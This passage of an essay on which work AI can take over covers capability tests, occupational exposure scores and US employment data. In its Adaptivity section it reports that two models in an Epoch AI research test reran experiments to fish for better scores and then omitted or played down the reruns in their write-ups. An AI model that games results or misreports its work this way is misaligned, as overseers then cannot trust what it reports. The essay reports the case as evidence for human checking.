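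*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examines records of jobs that several AI agents divided among themselves and identifies 14 ways in which the jobs went wrong. In some, an agent ignored what another had told it. In others, the team stopped too early or never checked the result. Similar failures are familiar in human offices. Models have improved so much since then that the failure rates are out of date, but the types of failure still indicate what a machine needs in order to organise work.

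Robot makers are now building systems that let machines share work. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes robots with different bodies, such as a wheeled rover and a humanoid, that communicate and hand tasks to each other. The same model identifies the right moment to act, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91 per cent accuracy. This ability is useful for teamwork, but running a team requires much more.

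Good results in tests of teams of software agents are weak evidence that machines can manage people. Agents may well be easier to organise than people, since they follow instructions at any hour and can share complete records. A head nurse has to get cooperation from tired staff, doctors who outrank nurses and frightened families, and the tests include none of these difficulties.

### Moravec's paradox

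In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He attributed this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so people find seeing and walking effortless and arithmetic hard, although seeing and walking require much more computation.

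The paradox still describes fairly well which tasks are hard for machines. Across 19 skills, Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between people's accuracy and models' accuracy, so the skills that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. In the Artificial Analysis humanoid test, for example, one model could do sums on an abacus without a mistake but never loaded the washing machine.

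Moravec's paradox describes which skills are harder for machines, but it doesn't imply that machines will stay bad at them. Walking used to be a standard example of a hard skill, yet no model had trouble with it in the simulated tests. Vision is getting closer to human level with each new version, while hand control remains well behind vision. Manual workers who count on the paradox for job security are relying on a gap that narrowed a good deal during 2026.

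The paradox also reverses the pattern of the steam age, when machines took over physical effort and left the thinking to people. A language model can draft a contract more easily than it can put a plate in a rack. For someone who loses office work to such a model, manual jobs may last longer, though many pay less.

### Polanyi's paradox

Work that relies on tacit knowledge is hard to automate, a problem economists call Polanyi's paradox. Robots now learn some of this work from examples.

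In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a designer of such tests explains how the robots are trained. A person does a task hundreds of times by operating the robot remotely, and a model trained on the recordings then does it alone. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to insert a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras, by adding more demonstrations. The designer had expected both tasks to require a sense of touch.

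Robots have learned to spread peanut butter from hundreds of human demonstrations, without anyone explaining how hard to press the knife. On this evidence, machines have got round Polanyi's paradox, the difficulty of automating skills that people can't fully explain. But this training requires someone who already has the skill, a robot that can record it and a task that people can repeat. It suits such tasks better than calming a frightened horse or repairing a one-off machine. Tacit knowledge probably still protects people who do the latter kind of work, whatever employment records show about its value in the wider economy.

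Under older forms of automation, experts who couldn't put a skill into words were hard to replace. They can now pass that skill to a machine by doing the job in front of a camera or through a robot's controls, without needing to understand it.

### Adaptivity

Repairers, emergency workers and researchers are paid in large part to deal with problems that nobody planned for. This ability is hard to test in a machine, because the test has to contain something new to it, and models were trained on a large part of everything ever published.

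*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to get round this. Epoch asked two models to invent a better way of training AI models. Human researchers had recently published one, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but the two models had never seen their paper. Each was given 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

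OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement on a generous assessment, and 15 per cent after allowing for how much its method slowed training. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

Both models then reported inflated results. When their ideas failed, they reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described the reruns in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check everything such an agent reports. An agent that takes over research work therefore also creates some checking work, though checking an experiment usually takes fewer people than running one.

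The test shows that these models fell short of a human success, which is a higher standard than ordinary human performance. SDPO is an idea that worked and became a published paper, while most ideas that researchers try do not. If Epoch had given a few human teams the same budget and no knowledge of SDPO, most of them would probably have failed too.

Newer models did better, partly because the SDPO paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting the source. Fable 5.1 started to build it but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so implementing a known idea was difficult, as well as coming up with a new one.

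These results may soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in November that the abilities used in AI research were advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

Models also fail to adapt on a much smaller scale. Kelly and colleagues found that in 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a problem instead of the one it was given. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition had been changed. People make this mistake too, especially when they are in a hurry, but a machine that has read the textbook thousands of times is more prone to it.

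Driving shows why this matters outside tests. Driverless taxis handle ordinary traffic well enough to carry paying passengers in several cities, but their designers can't list every situation in advance. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which it was meant to pull over, so it dragged her about six metres towards the kerb. Pulling over is sensible after nearly every accident, but most human drivers would have realised that someone was under the car.

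We can't judge from one accident whether driverless cars are safer than people on average, and they could be much safer while still making errors that no person would make. For employment, average safety may matter less than how a company deals with situations its cars can't handle. If one remote operator can help twenty cars out of trouble, most of the driving jobs disappear even if the cars never become fully adaptable.

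### Knowledge retrieval

Much of the work of librarians, junior lawyers, pharmacists and support staff is finding out what is already known, and this is where machines are strongest. In 2023 Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the subject got 65 per cent right. Skilled people from other fields, with unlimited use of the web and about half an hour for each question, got 34 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39 per cent. By the end of 2024 OpenAI's o1 model was outscoring the experts, and tests of this type no longer distinguish well between the leading models.

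Employers need to know how often a machine gives wrong answers as well as how often it gives correct ones, since a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on short factual questions. The older model answered 24 per cent correctly and the newer one 22 per cent. But the older model answered 75 per cent wrongly and the newer one only 26 per cent, because it declined to answer about half the questions. Both models are now out of date, but the comparison shows that accuracy alone reveals little about the harm a machine's wrong answers could do.

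Models still seldom answer "I don't know". In the test by Kelly and colleagues, the model gave no definite answer in only 4 per cent of failures. Wrong answers from Anthropic's models included some doubt or an alternative in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for Google's and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. Nobody measured how often the models hedged when they were right, so hedging may be a poor sign of error.

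People are not reliable on this point either. Three of the four people who took the test by Kelly and colleagues named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. People's main advantage is knowledge that no one has written down, such as which supplier always delivers late or which surgeon prefers a telephone call to a message. They can also get such knowledge by asking around, which a machine can do only if it has colleagues who are willing to tell it.

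### Three job titles taken apart

The four capabilities can be used to assess what a new job title requires. Conference planner entered the census index in 1990 and cybersecurity analyst in 2018. Wind turbine erector is in the same industry as wind turbine technician, which entered in 2010. The ratings in the table are illustrative. They are based on a plain reading of what each job involves, and nobody has measured them.

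| Capability | Conference planner | Wind turbine erector | Cybersecurity analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Low: checking that a room suits the event | High: watching a blade swing on a crane | Low: most of the evidence is text on a screen |
| Coordination | High: getting hotels, speakers and caterers to fit together | High: handling heavy parts in step with a crew | Medium: getting other departments to act on a warning |
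| Adaptivity | High: replacing a speaker who cancels that morning | Medium: stopping or replanning when the wind rises | High: recognising an attack nobody has seen before |
| Knowledge retrieval | Medium: comparing venues, prices and rules | Medium: following the maker's instructions | High: matching odd behaviour to known weaknesses |

None of the three titles requires a capability that older jobs did not. Banquet managers coordinated caterers and guests long before conference planning was a job, steel erectors worked at height with cranes, and fraud investigators searched ledgers for signs of fraud. This supports the premise that new tasks draw on the same capabilities as old ones, though each title also requires specific knowledge that a machine would have to learn. If robots learned to handle heavy parts reliably in bad weather, they would compete with wind turbine erectors, steel erectors,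 roofers and crane signallers, as well as workers in the next new construction job.

The age of a job title is a poor guide to how exposed the job is to automation. The newest of the three, the cybersecurity analyst, works entirely at a computer and relies heavily on finding known information, which suits language models very well. The erector's work depends on sight and physical control, where machines are weaker, and takes place outdoors in the wind, where humanoid robots have had no notable success in tests. The planner falls between them. A language model can compare venues and write to speakers, but the job also depends on hotels and caterers cooperating when something goes wrong.

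Some jobs also require more reliability than others. A planner who books the wrong room can usually fix the mistake with a phone call, but an erector who misjudges a swinging blade may kill somebody. A machine that succeeded 98 per cent of the time at both jobs could be good enough to take over much of the planner's work and still be useless for the erector's.

### What four capabilities leave out

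The four capabilities overlap, so a test can rarely isolate one of them. Kelly and colleagues began with five broad areas but divided them into 23 narrower ones after finding that single questions often mixed several skills. Even so, a robot that fails to load a dishwasher may have misjudged where the rack was, gripped the plate badly or failed to correct itself when the plate slipped. The models that knew about SDPO and still fell short may have lacked adaptivity, or knowledge of the code they were working in. Tests that set a whole work assignment don't have to separate these causes, but they reveal less about why a machine failed.

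For the same reason, adding up the ratings in the table does not give a meaningful total for each job. Whether a machine can do a job often depends on its weakest ability. A machine with excellent sight and knowledge but poor hands does none of the erector's lifting, and its other abilities make little difference until someone redesigns the job around it.

Most test results also leave out how long the machine took and what it cost. A robot that takes ten minutes to fold a shirt has the capability but is too slow for a laundry to use.

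Part of what people contribute to a job is accountability rather than capability. A radiologist who signs a report is answerable for it, and can be sued by the patient or struck off by the licensing board. A conference planner commits a client to contracts. A cybersecurity analyst may have to decide whether to cut off a hospital's network in the middle of the day, and will have to explain the decision afterwards. If a machine made the same decision equally well, the hospital could hold only itself or the software's maker responsible.

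People often trust a colleague because of a long record and because the colleague has a reputation to lose. After models concealed their reruns in Epoch's test, their results were less useful to researchers, even if the underlying work in other cases was good. A record of reliable behaviour could lead people to place some of this trust in machines, and tests of repeated performance are one way to build that record.

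A parliament can change who has the legal authority to do a task, whether or not machines have improved. Until then, the law can protect a job title without protecting much of the work. If the law requires a radiologist to sign every report and software does nearly all the reading, one radiologist might sign for scans that used to occupy ten. The title would stay in the index, but the other nine radiologists would need other work.

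## Estimates of how much of each occupation machines can do

A job requires several capabilities at once, so separate tests of sight, movement and knowledge cannot show how much of it a machine could do. Some researchers therefore give machines whole work assignments and ask people who work in the occupation to judge the results. Others score each task in an occupation for whether a machine could do it.

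### Tests on whole assignments

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT, 2026) is the broadest test of models on work assignments. It draws on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks in each occupation. The researchers kept only tasks in which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time, which excluded purely physical work. They collected realistic examples of 6,648 of these tasks, gave each example to five of 41 models, and asked people with experience of the work to rate the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 means a manager could use the answer without editing it.

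OpenAI's GDPval test covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American output. Professionals wrote the assignments, such as preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment, and other professionals compare a machine's answer with a human expert's. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, consists of projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the website Upwork, such as redesigning an engagement ring around a different stone.

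| | Mertens and colleagues | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments | 12,078 | 1,320 | 240 |
| Typical output | Text of up to 700 words | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, animations, 3D models, audio |
| Time a person needs | Mostly 1–10 hours | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average |
| Success means | Usable without edits | At least as good as an expert's version | At least as good as the freelancer's version |
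| Best score against people | Over 70% on 90-minute tasks (2025) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The same model can score high on one of these tests and low on another. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9 per cent of GDPval assignments, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, but scored 6.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. GDPval mainly asks for research and writing, which language models do best. Most Remote Labor Index projects require operating professional design software and seeing whether the result looks right.

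Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* found that earlier models' work was amateurish in 46 per cent of failed projects and incomplete in 36 per cent. GPT-5.5 was asked for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was malformed, which a hurried client might have missed.

An AI system that the Center built to replace its human judges was poor at catching such things. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human judges did. Opening and inspecting the files takes the same skills that the machines doing the projects lack.

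The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5 per cent to 15.8 per cent in under a year. Part of the rise comes from more generous test conditions. The first models had an hour and $30 of computing for each project, while the newest had up to 24 hours, $50 or $150 of computing, and a second agent that criticised the work until it improved. The newer conditions are a fair test of what machines can do now, but the rise in scores overstates how much the models themselves improved. Anthropic has since released two successors to Fable 5, so the record of 15.8 per cent, from July 2026, is probably out of date.

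GDPval has the opposite problem, because the best models have little room left to improve on it. Artificial Analysis now uses its tasks to compare models with each other instead of with people. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol 254 points above GPT-5.5 on this ranking, which on the usual Elo scale means that Sol would win about 81 per cent of comparisons between the two. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. Models are still improving at office assignments, but the ranking does not measure how far ahead of professionals they now are.

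Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even perfect scores on such benchmarks would not mean that machines could do whole jobs. In both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the machine receives one complete set of instructions and returns one result. Office workers have to find out what the client wants, search through years of files and revise the work after complaints. Brand and Burnham expect machines that score highly to change jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it.

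### Success on longer tasks

Machines might be expected to do worst at tasks that take people longest. This was true of research and programming tasks in tests by METR, where success fell steeply with length. Mertens and colleagues found a much gentler slope. Their results for all models together fit this formula:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes a person needs)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. The formula gives a success rate of 63 per cent for a one-hour task, 57 per cent for a ten-hour task and 50 per cent for a hundred-hour task. The formula's slope is −0.27, while the slope in METR's data is −1.08. With METR's slope, a model that succeeded at 63 per cent of one-hour tasks would succeed at only 37 per cent of ten-hour tasks and 17 per cent of hundred-hour tasks.

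On the Remote Labor Index, models do no worse on tasks that take people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe music, which a skilled person does fairly quickly.

The slope affects how workers would experience automation. If it is steep, a modest improvement lets machines do a whole range of tasks that they used to fail almost every time. If it is shallow, machines get gradually better at everything. Mertens and colleagues call the steep case a crashing wave and the shallow case a rising tide. A rising tide gives workers more warning but leaves them fewer tasks to move to.

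Mertens and colleagues think the difference arises mainly because METR's tasks usually have a right answer, such as finding a particular bug, while most office work allows many acceptable answers. Their test design may also have flattened the slope. 700 words seem unlikely to replace a week's work, so some raters may have judged a good summary of a long task as if it were the completed work.

A shallow slope also means machines failed at many short tasks. In 2025 the best models reached an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of about five minutes or less. Their success rates were rising by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If that continues, models will do most of these tasks acceptably 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues consider this a fast scenario, because it requires computing power to keep growing at its recent pace.

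### From tasks to a score for each occupation

Tests like these are slow and expensive because people have to judge the results. Exposure scores estimate what machines can do without testing them, so they cover every occupation at lower cost.

In the best-known early estimate, from 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford used experts' judgements to score 702 American occupations for how easily computers could take them over, and concluded that 47 per cent of jobs were at high risk. In the main reply, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn scored individual workers' tasks instead of whole occupations, and the estimate for developed countries fell to between 9 and 14 per cent (Gupta and Kumar, 2026, *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*).

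Estimates for whole occupations differ from estimates for individual workers because people with the same title do different work. Suppose the average bookkeeper spends 75 per cent of the week on tasks that software could do, and 70 per cent or more counts as high risk. Scoring the occupation as a whole puts every bookkeeper at high risk. If half of them spend enough time advising customers or chasing late payers to fall below 70 per cent, scoring workers individually puts only the other half at high risk.

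In 2021 Felten, Raj and Seamans instead broke jobs down into abilities. O\*NET rates how much each occupation relies on 52 abilities, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity. An occupation scores high if it relies most on the abilities in which AI has advanced furthest. Such scores go out of date as machines improve. Gupta and Kumar, using a similar method, rate AI's manual dexterity at 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, on the grounds that it has no physical capability. Robots' progress during 2026 already makes that figure look low.

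Eloundou and colleagues (2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model, alone or with additional software, could halve the time it takes. People and GPT-4 rated the tasks. 80 per cent of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and well-paid jobs that require a degree were the most exposed. Economists had previously expected automation to affect mainly routine work.

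### A conference planner's score

The conference planner can show how researchers calculate a score. The hours and success rates in this table are invented.

| Task | Hours a week | Could a model halve the time? | Machine's success rate | Workflow coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to speakers and guests | 10 | Yes | 90% | 100% |
| Comparing venues and prices | 8 | Yes | 90% | 100% |
| Keeping the budget and timetable | 6 | Yes | 80% | 100% |
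| Negotiating with hotels and caterers | 8 | Yes | 50% | 75% |
| Running the event on the day | 8 | No | 10% | 48% |

The simplest score counts the hours spent on exposed tasks. That is 32 hours out of 40, or 80 per cent.

Gupta and Kumar use a more elaborate score, multiplying each task's weight by the machine's success rate and by workflow coverage, the degree to which a machine could finish the task without handing it back to a person. They cut coverage by 25 per cent if a task requires personal rapport, 30 per cent if somebody must be legally accountable, 40 per cent if it requires physical presence and 20 per cent if it involves frequent surprises. Running the event requires presence and involves surprises, so its coverage is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent. The total for all the tasks is about 24.4 hours out of 40, or 61 per cent.

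Finally, Gupta and Kumar multiply the result by an assumed rate of adoption. Their formula gives a rate of 75 per cent in San Francisco and 41 per cent in New York in 2026, so the planner's score is 46 per cent in San Francisco and 25 per cent in New York. They would class the San Francisco planner as at moderate risk and the New York planner as at low risk, though both do the same work and have access to the same machines.

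The deductions are crude too. Gupta and Kumar choose which tasks to mark down by searching O\*NET's descriptions for words such as "negotiate" and "on-site", and they acknowledge that this misses tasks that involve personal contact but whose descriptions contain no such word. Judges come out among their most exposed occupations because a 30 per cent deduction does not adequately reflect that the law reserves a judge's main work for people.

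### The scores in use now

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which projects employment in about 800 occupations, used the scores by Felten and colleagues, and later those by Eloundou and colleagues, to choose which occupations to study for effects of AI. In August 2026 it published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which sorts occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure.

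According to TechInformed, a trade publication, the agency combined five outside sources, three that estimate what AI could do and two that use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. Combining them makes the result less dependent on any one team's judgement. However, the categories rank occupations against each other. "Very high" means more exposed than most, so the categories would stay the same if machines became equally better at everything.

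The agency says the categories are not forecasts, and its projections to 2035 support this. Web developers and customer service representatives are both among the 206 occupations with very high exposure, but the agency projects that employment will grow by nearly 4 per cent for web developers and fall by 5 per cent, or 141,800 jobs, for customer service representatives. It expects employment of telephone operators to fall by nearly 28 per cent, mainly because of automated phone systems.

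These projections are weak evidence that exposed workers are safe. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that it assumes technology will progress about as fast as in the past, and departs from historical trends only where the evidence is convincing. If AI makes automation much faster than before, the projections will be wrong.

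*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), from OpenAI, tries to go beyond exposure. It sorts 921 occupations, covering about 148 million American jobs, by whether AI can do much of the work, whether a person must still be involved, and whether lower prices would increase demand enough to keep people employed. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's summary, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026).

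| Group | Share of jobs | Theoretical exposure | Realised exposure | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers |
| Likely to reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | Lawyers, accountants, teachers |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | Tutors, personal financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | Electricians, plumbers, roofers |

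Theoretical exposure is the share of working time spent on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues judged a language model could affect. It is higher in the jobs that could grow than in those likely to reorganise, so ranking job prospects by exposure alone would put some of the jobs with the best prospects near the bottom.

The weakest part of the framework is its estimate of how demand responds to prices. Richmond obtained it by asking an OpenAI model how much more of an occupation's output people would buy if the price fell by 10 per cent. Richmond calls the answers largely consistent with published research, but the model's estimates for teachers range from 0.30 to 0.45 per cent for each 1 per cent change in price, while one study of Wisconsin teachers found a response of 0.72 per cent.

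OpenAI's two documents also seem to disagree about software developers. Richmond lists them among the occupations whose output is most sensitive to price, which should put them in the group that could grow, while the summary gives them as an example of jobs likely to reorganise. OpenAI sells the technology and has an interest in reassuring people about it, though Richmond says that 42 per cent of jobs are in groups where employment may fall.

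### Why exposed jobs may survive

Many of the tasks in a job are hard to separate. This is the theme of *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. Chicago Booth Review quotes their description of most jobs as "bundles of tasks that must be performed together". For example, a conference planner who writes to the speakers learns that one cannot appear before noon and another dislikes the caterer. Knowing this helps the planner negotiate with the hotel, and helps again when somebody cancels on the morning of the event. If a machine writes the letters, the planner has to read what it agreed to, which uses up some of the time saved.

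Gupta and Kumar reply that AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps, can take over the whole bundle of tasks in a job. A paralegal's job looked safe even if machines could do 80 per cent of its tasks, because somebody had to decide what to research first and when to consult a partner. An agent now makes some of those decisions. Gupta and Kumar imagine one person catching the errors of fifty bookkeeping agents, so that an employer would have no reason to keep fifty bookkeepers for the remaining tasks.

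The argument is right about what could happen, but by mid-2026 agents still failed at most complete projects on the Remote Labor Index, even with full instructions and no client to deal with. Bundling probably protects workers best when some of the knowledge never reaches a computer, or when the people they deal with expect a human. It protects a clerk much less when the whole job passes through a shared set of files.

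#### Cost

A machine that can do a task may still cost more than a worker. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 for each Remote Labor Index project, and fewer than one in six of its attempts succeeded. If it had spent the full budget each time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 in computing, compared with the average of $633 that the freelancers charged. Actual spending was lower than the cap, but a client would also have had to pay somebody to separate the acceptable projects from the rest.

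This obstacle may not last long. On another test of professional work, OpenAI found that two of its smaller GPT-5.6 models outperformed Fable 5 at about a sixteenth of the cost. Other expenses fall more slowly. Mertens and colleagues gave the models all the information they needed, but an employer has to connect a model to its records, control what it can access and meet legal requirements. These "last-mile" costs are largely the same whether ten people or ten thousand do the task, so they discourage small firms most.

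#### Slow adoption

OpenAI's comparison of theoretical and realised exposure suggests that people use AI for only a fraction of what it could do. Even in the group at high automation risk, realised exposure is 23.8 per cent, against a theoretical exposure of 90 per cent. The gap is probably real, but the figures do not measure it well.

Richmond compares a task's share of work-related ChatGPT conversations with its share of national working time, and counts the task as fully realised if the two match. A task could therefore count as fully realised even if few workers use ChatGPT for it, as long as they use it equally little for other tasks. The data could also understate AI use, because they cover only consumer accounts in the second half of 2025 and leave out other companies' products. The figures are more useful for comparing occupations than for estimating how much work AI has taken over.

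Some of the delay comes from rules rather than reluctance or cost. Court reporters rank among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but in most American jurisdictions a person must certify each transcript.

#### Growing demand

Lower prices can increase sales enough to keep everyone employed. If the planner's 32 exposed hours fall to 16, the same work takes 24 hours instead of 40, a saving of 40 per cent. What happens to the number of planners depends on sales:

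jobs afterwards ÷ jobs before = (1 − s) × (1 + e × c × s)

Here s is the share of labour saved, c is the share of the buyer's price that pays for that labour, and e is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. The formula is an approximation for the case where wages stay constant and sellers pass the whole saving on to buyers.

If planners sell planning as a separate service and their labour makes up the whole price, c is 1, and employment holds steady if e is about 1.7. That is near the top of Richmond's estimates, which reach about 1.8. But if buyers are deciding whether to hold a conference at all, planning may be only a tenth of the price, with the rest going on rooms, food and travel. Then e would have to be about 17, far above the estimate for any occupation.

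Cheaper planning would protect planners' jobs mainly by attracting organisations that used to plan their own events. Some of the planners' new work would therefore come from the secretaries and managers who did it before. A rise in one exposed occupation can hide a loss in another, and the framework does not fully allow for such effects.

### What exposure scores miss about new work

One objection to counting job titles is that titles can multiply while machines acquire the abilities those jobs require. Exposure scores address this more directly because they start from what machines can do and treat a new title, such as data scientist, the same way as an old one.

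But the scores cover a fixed list of existing tasks. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks that take equal time and machines can do six, so its exposure is 60 per cent. Machines then take over all six, and the workers gain four new tasks of the same length, two of which machines can already do. Until O\*NET revises its list, exposure is still 60 per cent. After the revision, the occupation has eight tasks, two of them exposed, so its exposure is 25 per cent. The occupation now looks much safer, though machines have taken over most of its original work. Neither figure shows that workers lost six tasks and gained four.

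Comparing exposure with the new titles in the census index would not show whether displacement is outpacing new work, because exposure measures time that machines could save, while the index counts titles that people hold. Gupta and Kumar also list seventeen emerging kinds of work, such as governing AI systems, but their score does not include them. Richmond's framework allows for growth in existing occupations but not for new ones.

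The task lists are also becoming a worse match for the jobs they describe. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* examines a sample of work-related messages from ChatGPT's business users whose departments and roles were known. Of these messages, 21.8 per cent concerned tasks that O\*NET associates with the user's own occupation, 16.8 per cent concerned another occupation's tasks, and the rest concerned general tasks such as writing emails. More than two in five of the occupation-specific messages were therefore about another occupation's tasks. These tasks are not new work, because they already existed in other occupations, but a score based on the official list would assign them to the wrong workers.

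The tests on assignments provide better evidence about tasks that do not exist yet. Mertens and colleagues found success rates between 50 and 69 per cent in all 22 groups of occupations, with legal work lowest and installation and repair highest. Repair ranked above legal work only because the test left out the physical part of the job. If models do about equally well at thousands of text-based tasks from such different jobs, they would probably do about as well at a new text-based task. This supports the premise that new tasks draw on the same capabilities as old ones, at least for work done in words. The gap between GPT-5.5's scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index suggests that this conclusion may not extend to other work.

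The new tasks that turn into jobs, however, tend to be those that machines did badly at the time, because an employer has little reason to hire anyone for a task that a machine already does well enough. A new title may therefore start out less exposed than related older titles, and workers' prospects depend on how quickly its exposure rises. To measure this, researchers would need to test machines every year on the tasks of the same new titles, and update the list of tasks as the jobs change.

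## Employment of workers most exposed to AI since 2022

If machines had been taking over work much faster than new work appeared, fewer Americans would probably have jobs by now. In November 2026 the US unemployment rate was 4.03 per cent, its lowest since January 2025, and 80.7 per cent of people aged 25 to 54 had a job, according to Berger's newsletter post *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026). Among everyone aged 16 and over, 59.3 per cent had a job, according to government figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

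Other measures for the same month looked worse. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Hourly wages had risen 3 per cent in a year while prices rose 3.7 per cent, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than it had a year earlier. One month's job count is noisy, though, and real wages can fall for many reasons besides automation.

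Unemployment can fall while jobs disappear if few people are joining the workforce. Berger prefers a corrected official series in which the labour force grew by 337,000 over the past year, compared with more than a million the year before. With so few new workers, adding a few tens of thousands of jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment steady. Low unemployment is therefore weak evidence that employers are creating many jobs.

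The Budget Lab at Yale University looked for shifts between occupations from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to August 2025. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly changed, and that the unemployed did not increasingly come from exposed jobs. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than when computers and the internet arrived, but the change had sped up before ChatGPT's release. The researchers acknowledge that their method would detect only large disruption and could miss problems in a single occupation or age group.

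### Young workers in American payroll records

ADP runs the payrolls of American firms that employ more than 26 million people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million of these workers each month, all full-time employees of firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure scores and divided them into five groups.

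| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |

The first two rows are consistent with the stability in the Yale figures. If the most exposed group had held 20 per cent of all jobs in 2022, growth of 4 per cent against 6 would have lowered its share to 19.6 per cent, a change few people would notice.

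The paper's main finding comes from the last two rows. If young people's employment in the exposed occupations had grown by 10 per cent, as it did in the other occupations, they would now hold 110 jobs for every 100 they held in November 2022. They hold 89, 19 per cent fewer. This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers in the exposed occupations have not fallen behind. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 per cent.

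Comparing more exposed occupations with less exposed ones can exaggerate the loss, because someone who gives up on programming and becomes a care worker lowers one group and raises the other. For every 100 young workers employed in November 2022, 57 were in the two most exposed groups and 43 in the other three. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47. If many of the four extra people in less exposed jobs would otherwise have gone into exposed ones, the real loss is closer to 11 per cent than to 19. But employment in the less exposed occupations grew by 5 to 16 per cent in every age group, so young workers did not move into them in unusual numbers.

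Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask its Claude models to do. These records distinguish requests that hand a task over (automating use) from requests for help with it. In occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between occupations), employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those over 40. In occupations where people mostly used Claude to help with their work, employment of young workers did not fall, and employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster.

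They explain the age difference by proposing that language models substitute for the codified knowledge recent graduates have and make experienced workers' tacit knowledge more useful. They scored occupations on both, using required schooling as the main sign of codified knowledge, and required experience and on-the-job training as signs of tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the second pattern holds after allowing for how many graduates an occupation employs, so the evidence is better for the claim about tacit knowledge.

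If the explanation is right, firms that stop filling junior jobs will eventually run short of the experienced workers whom AI now makes more productive, because people acquire tacit knowledge in those jobs.

### Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023

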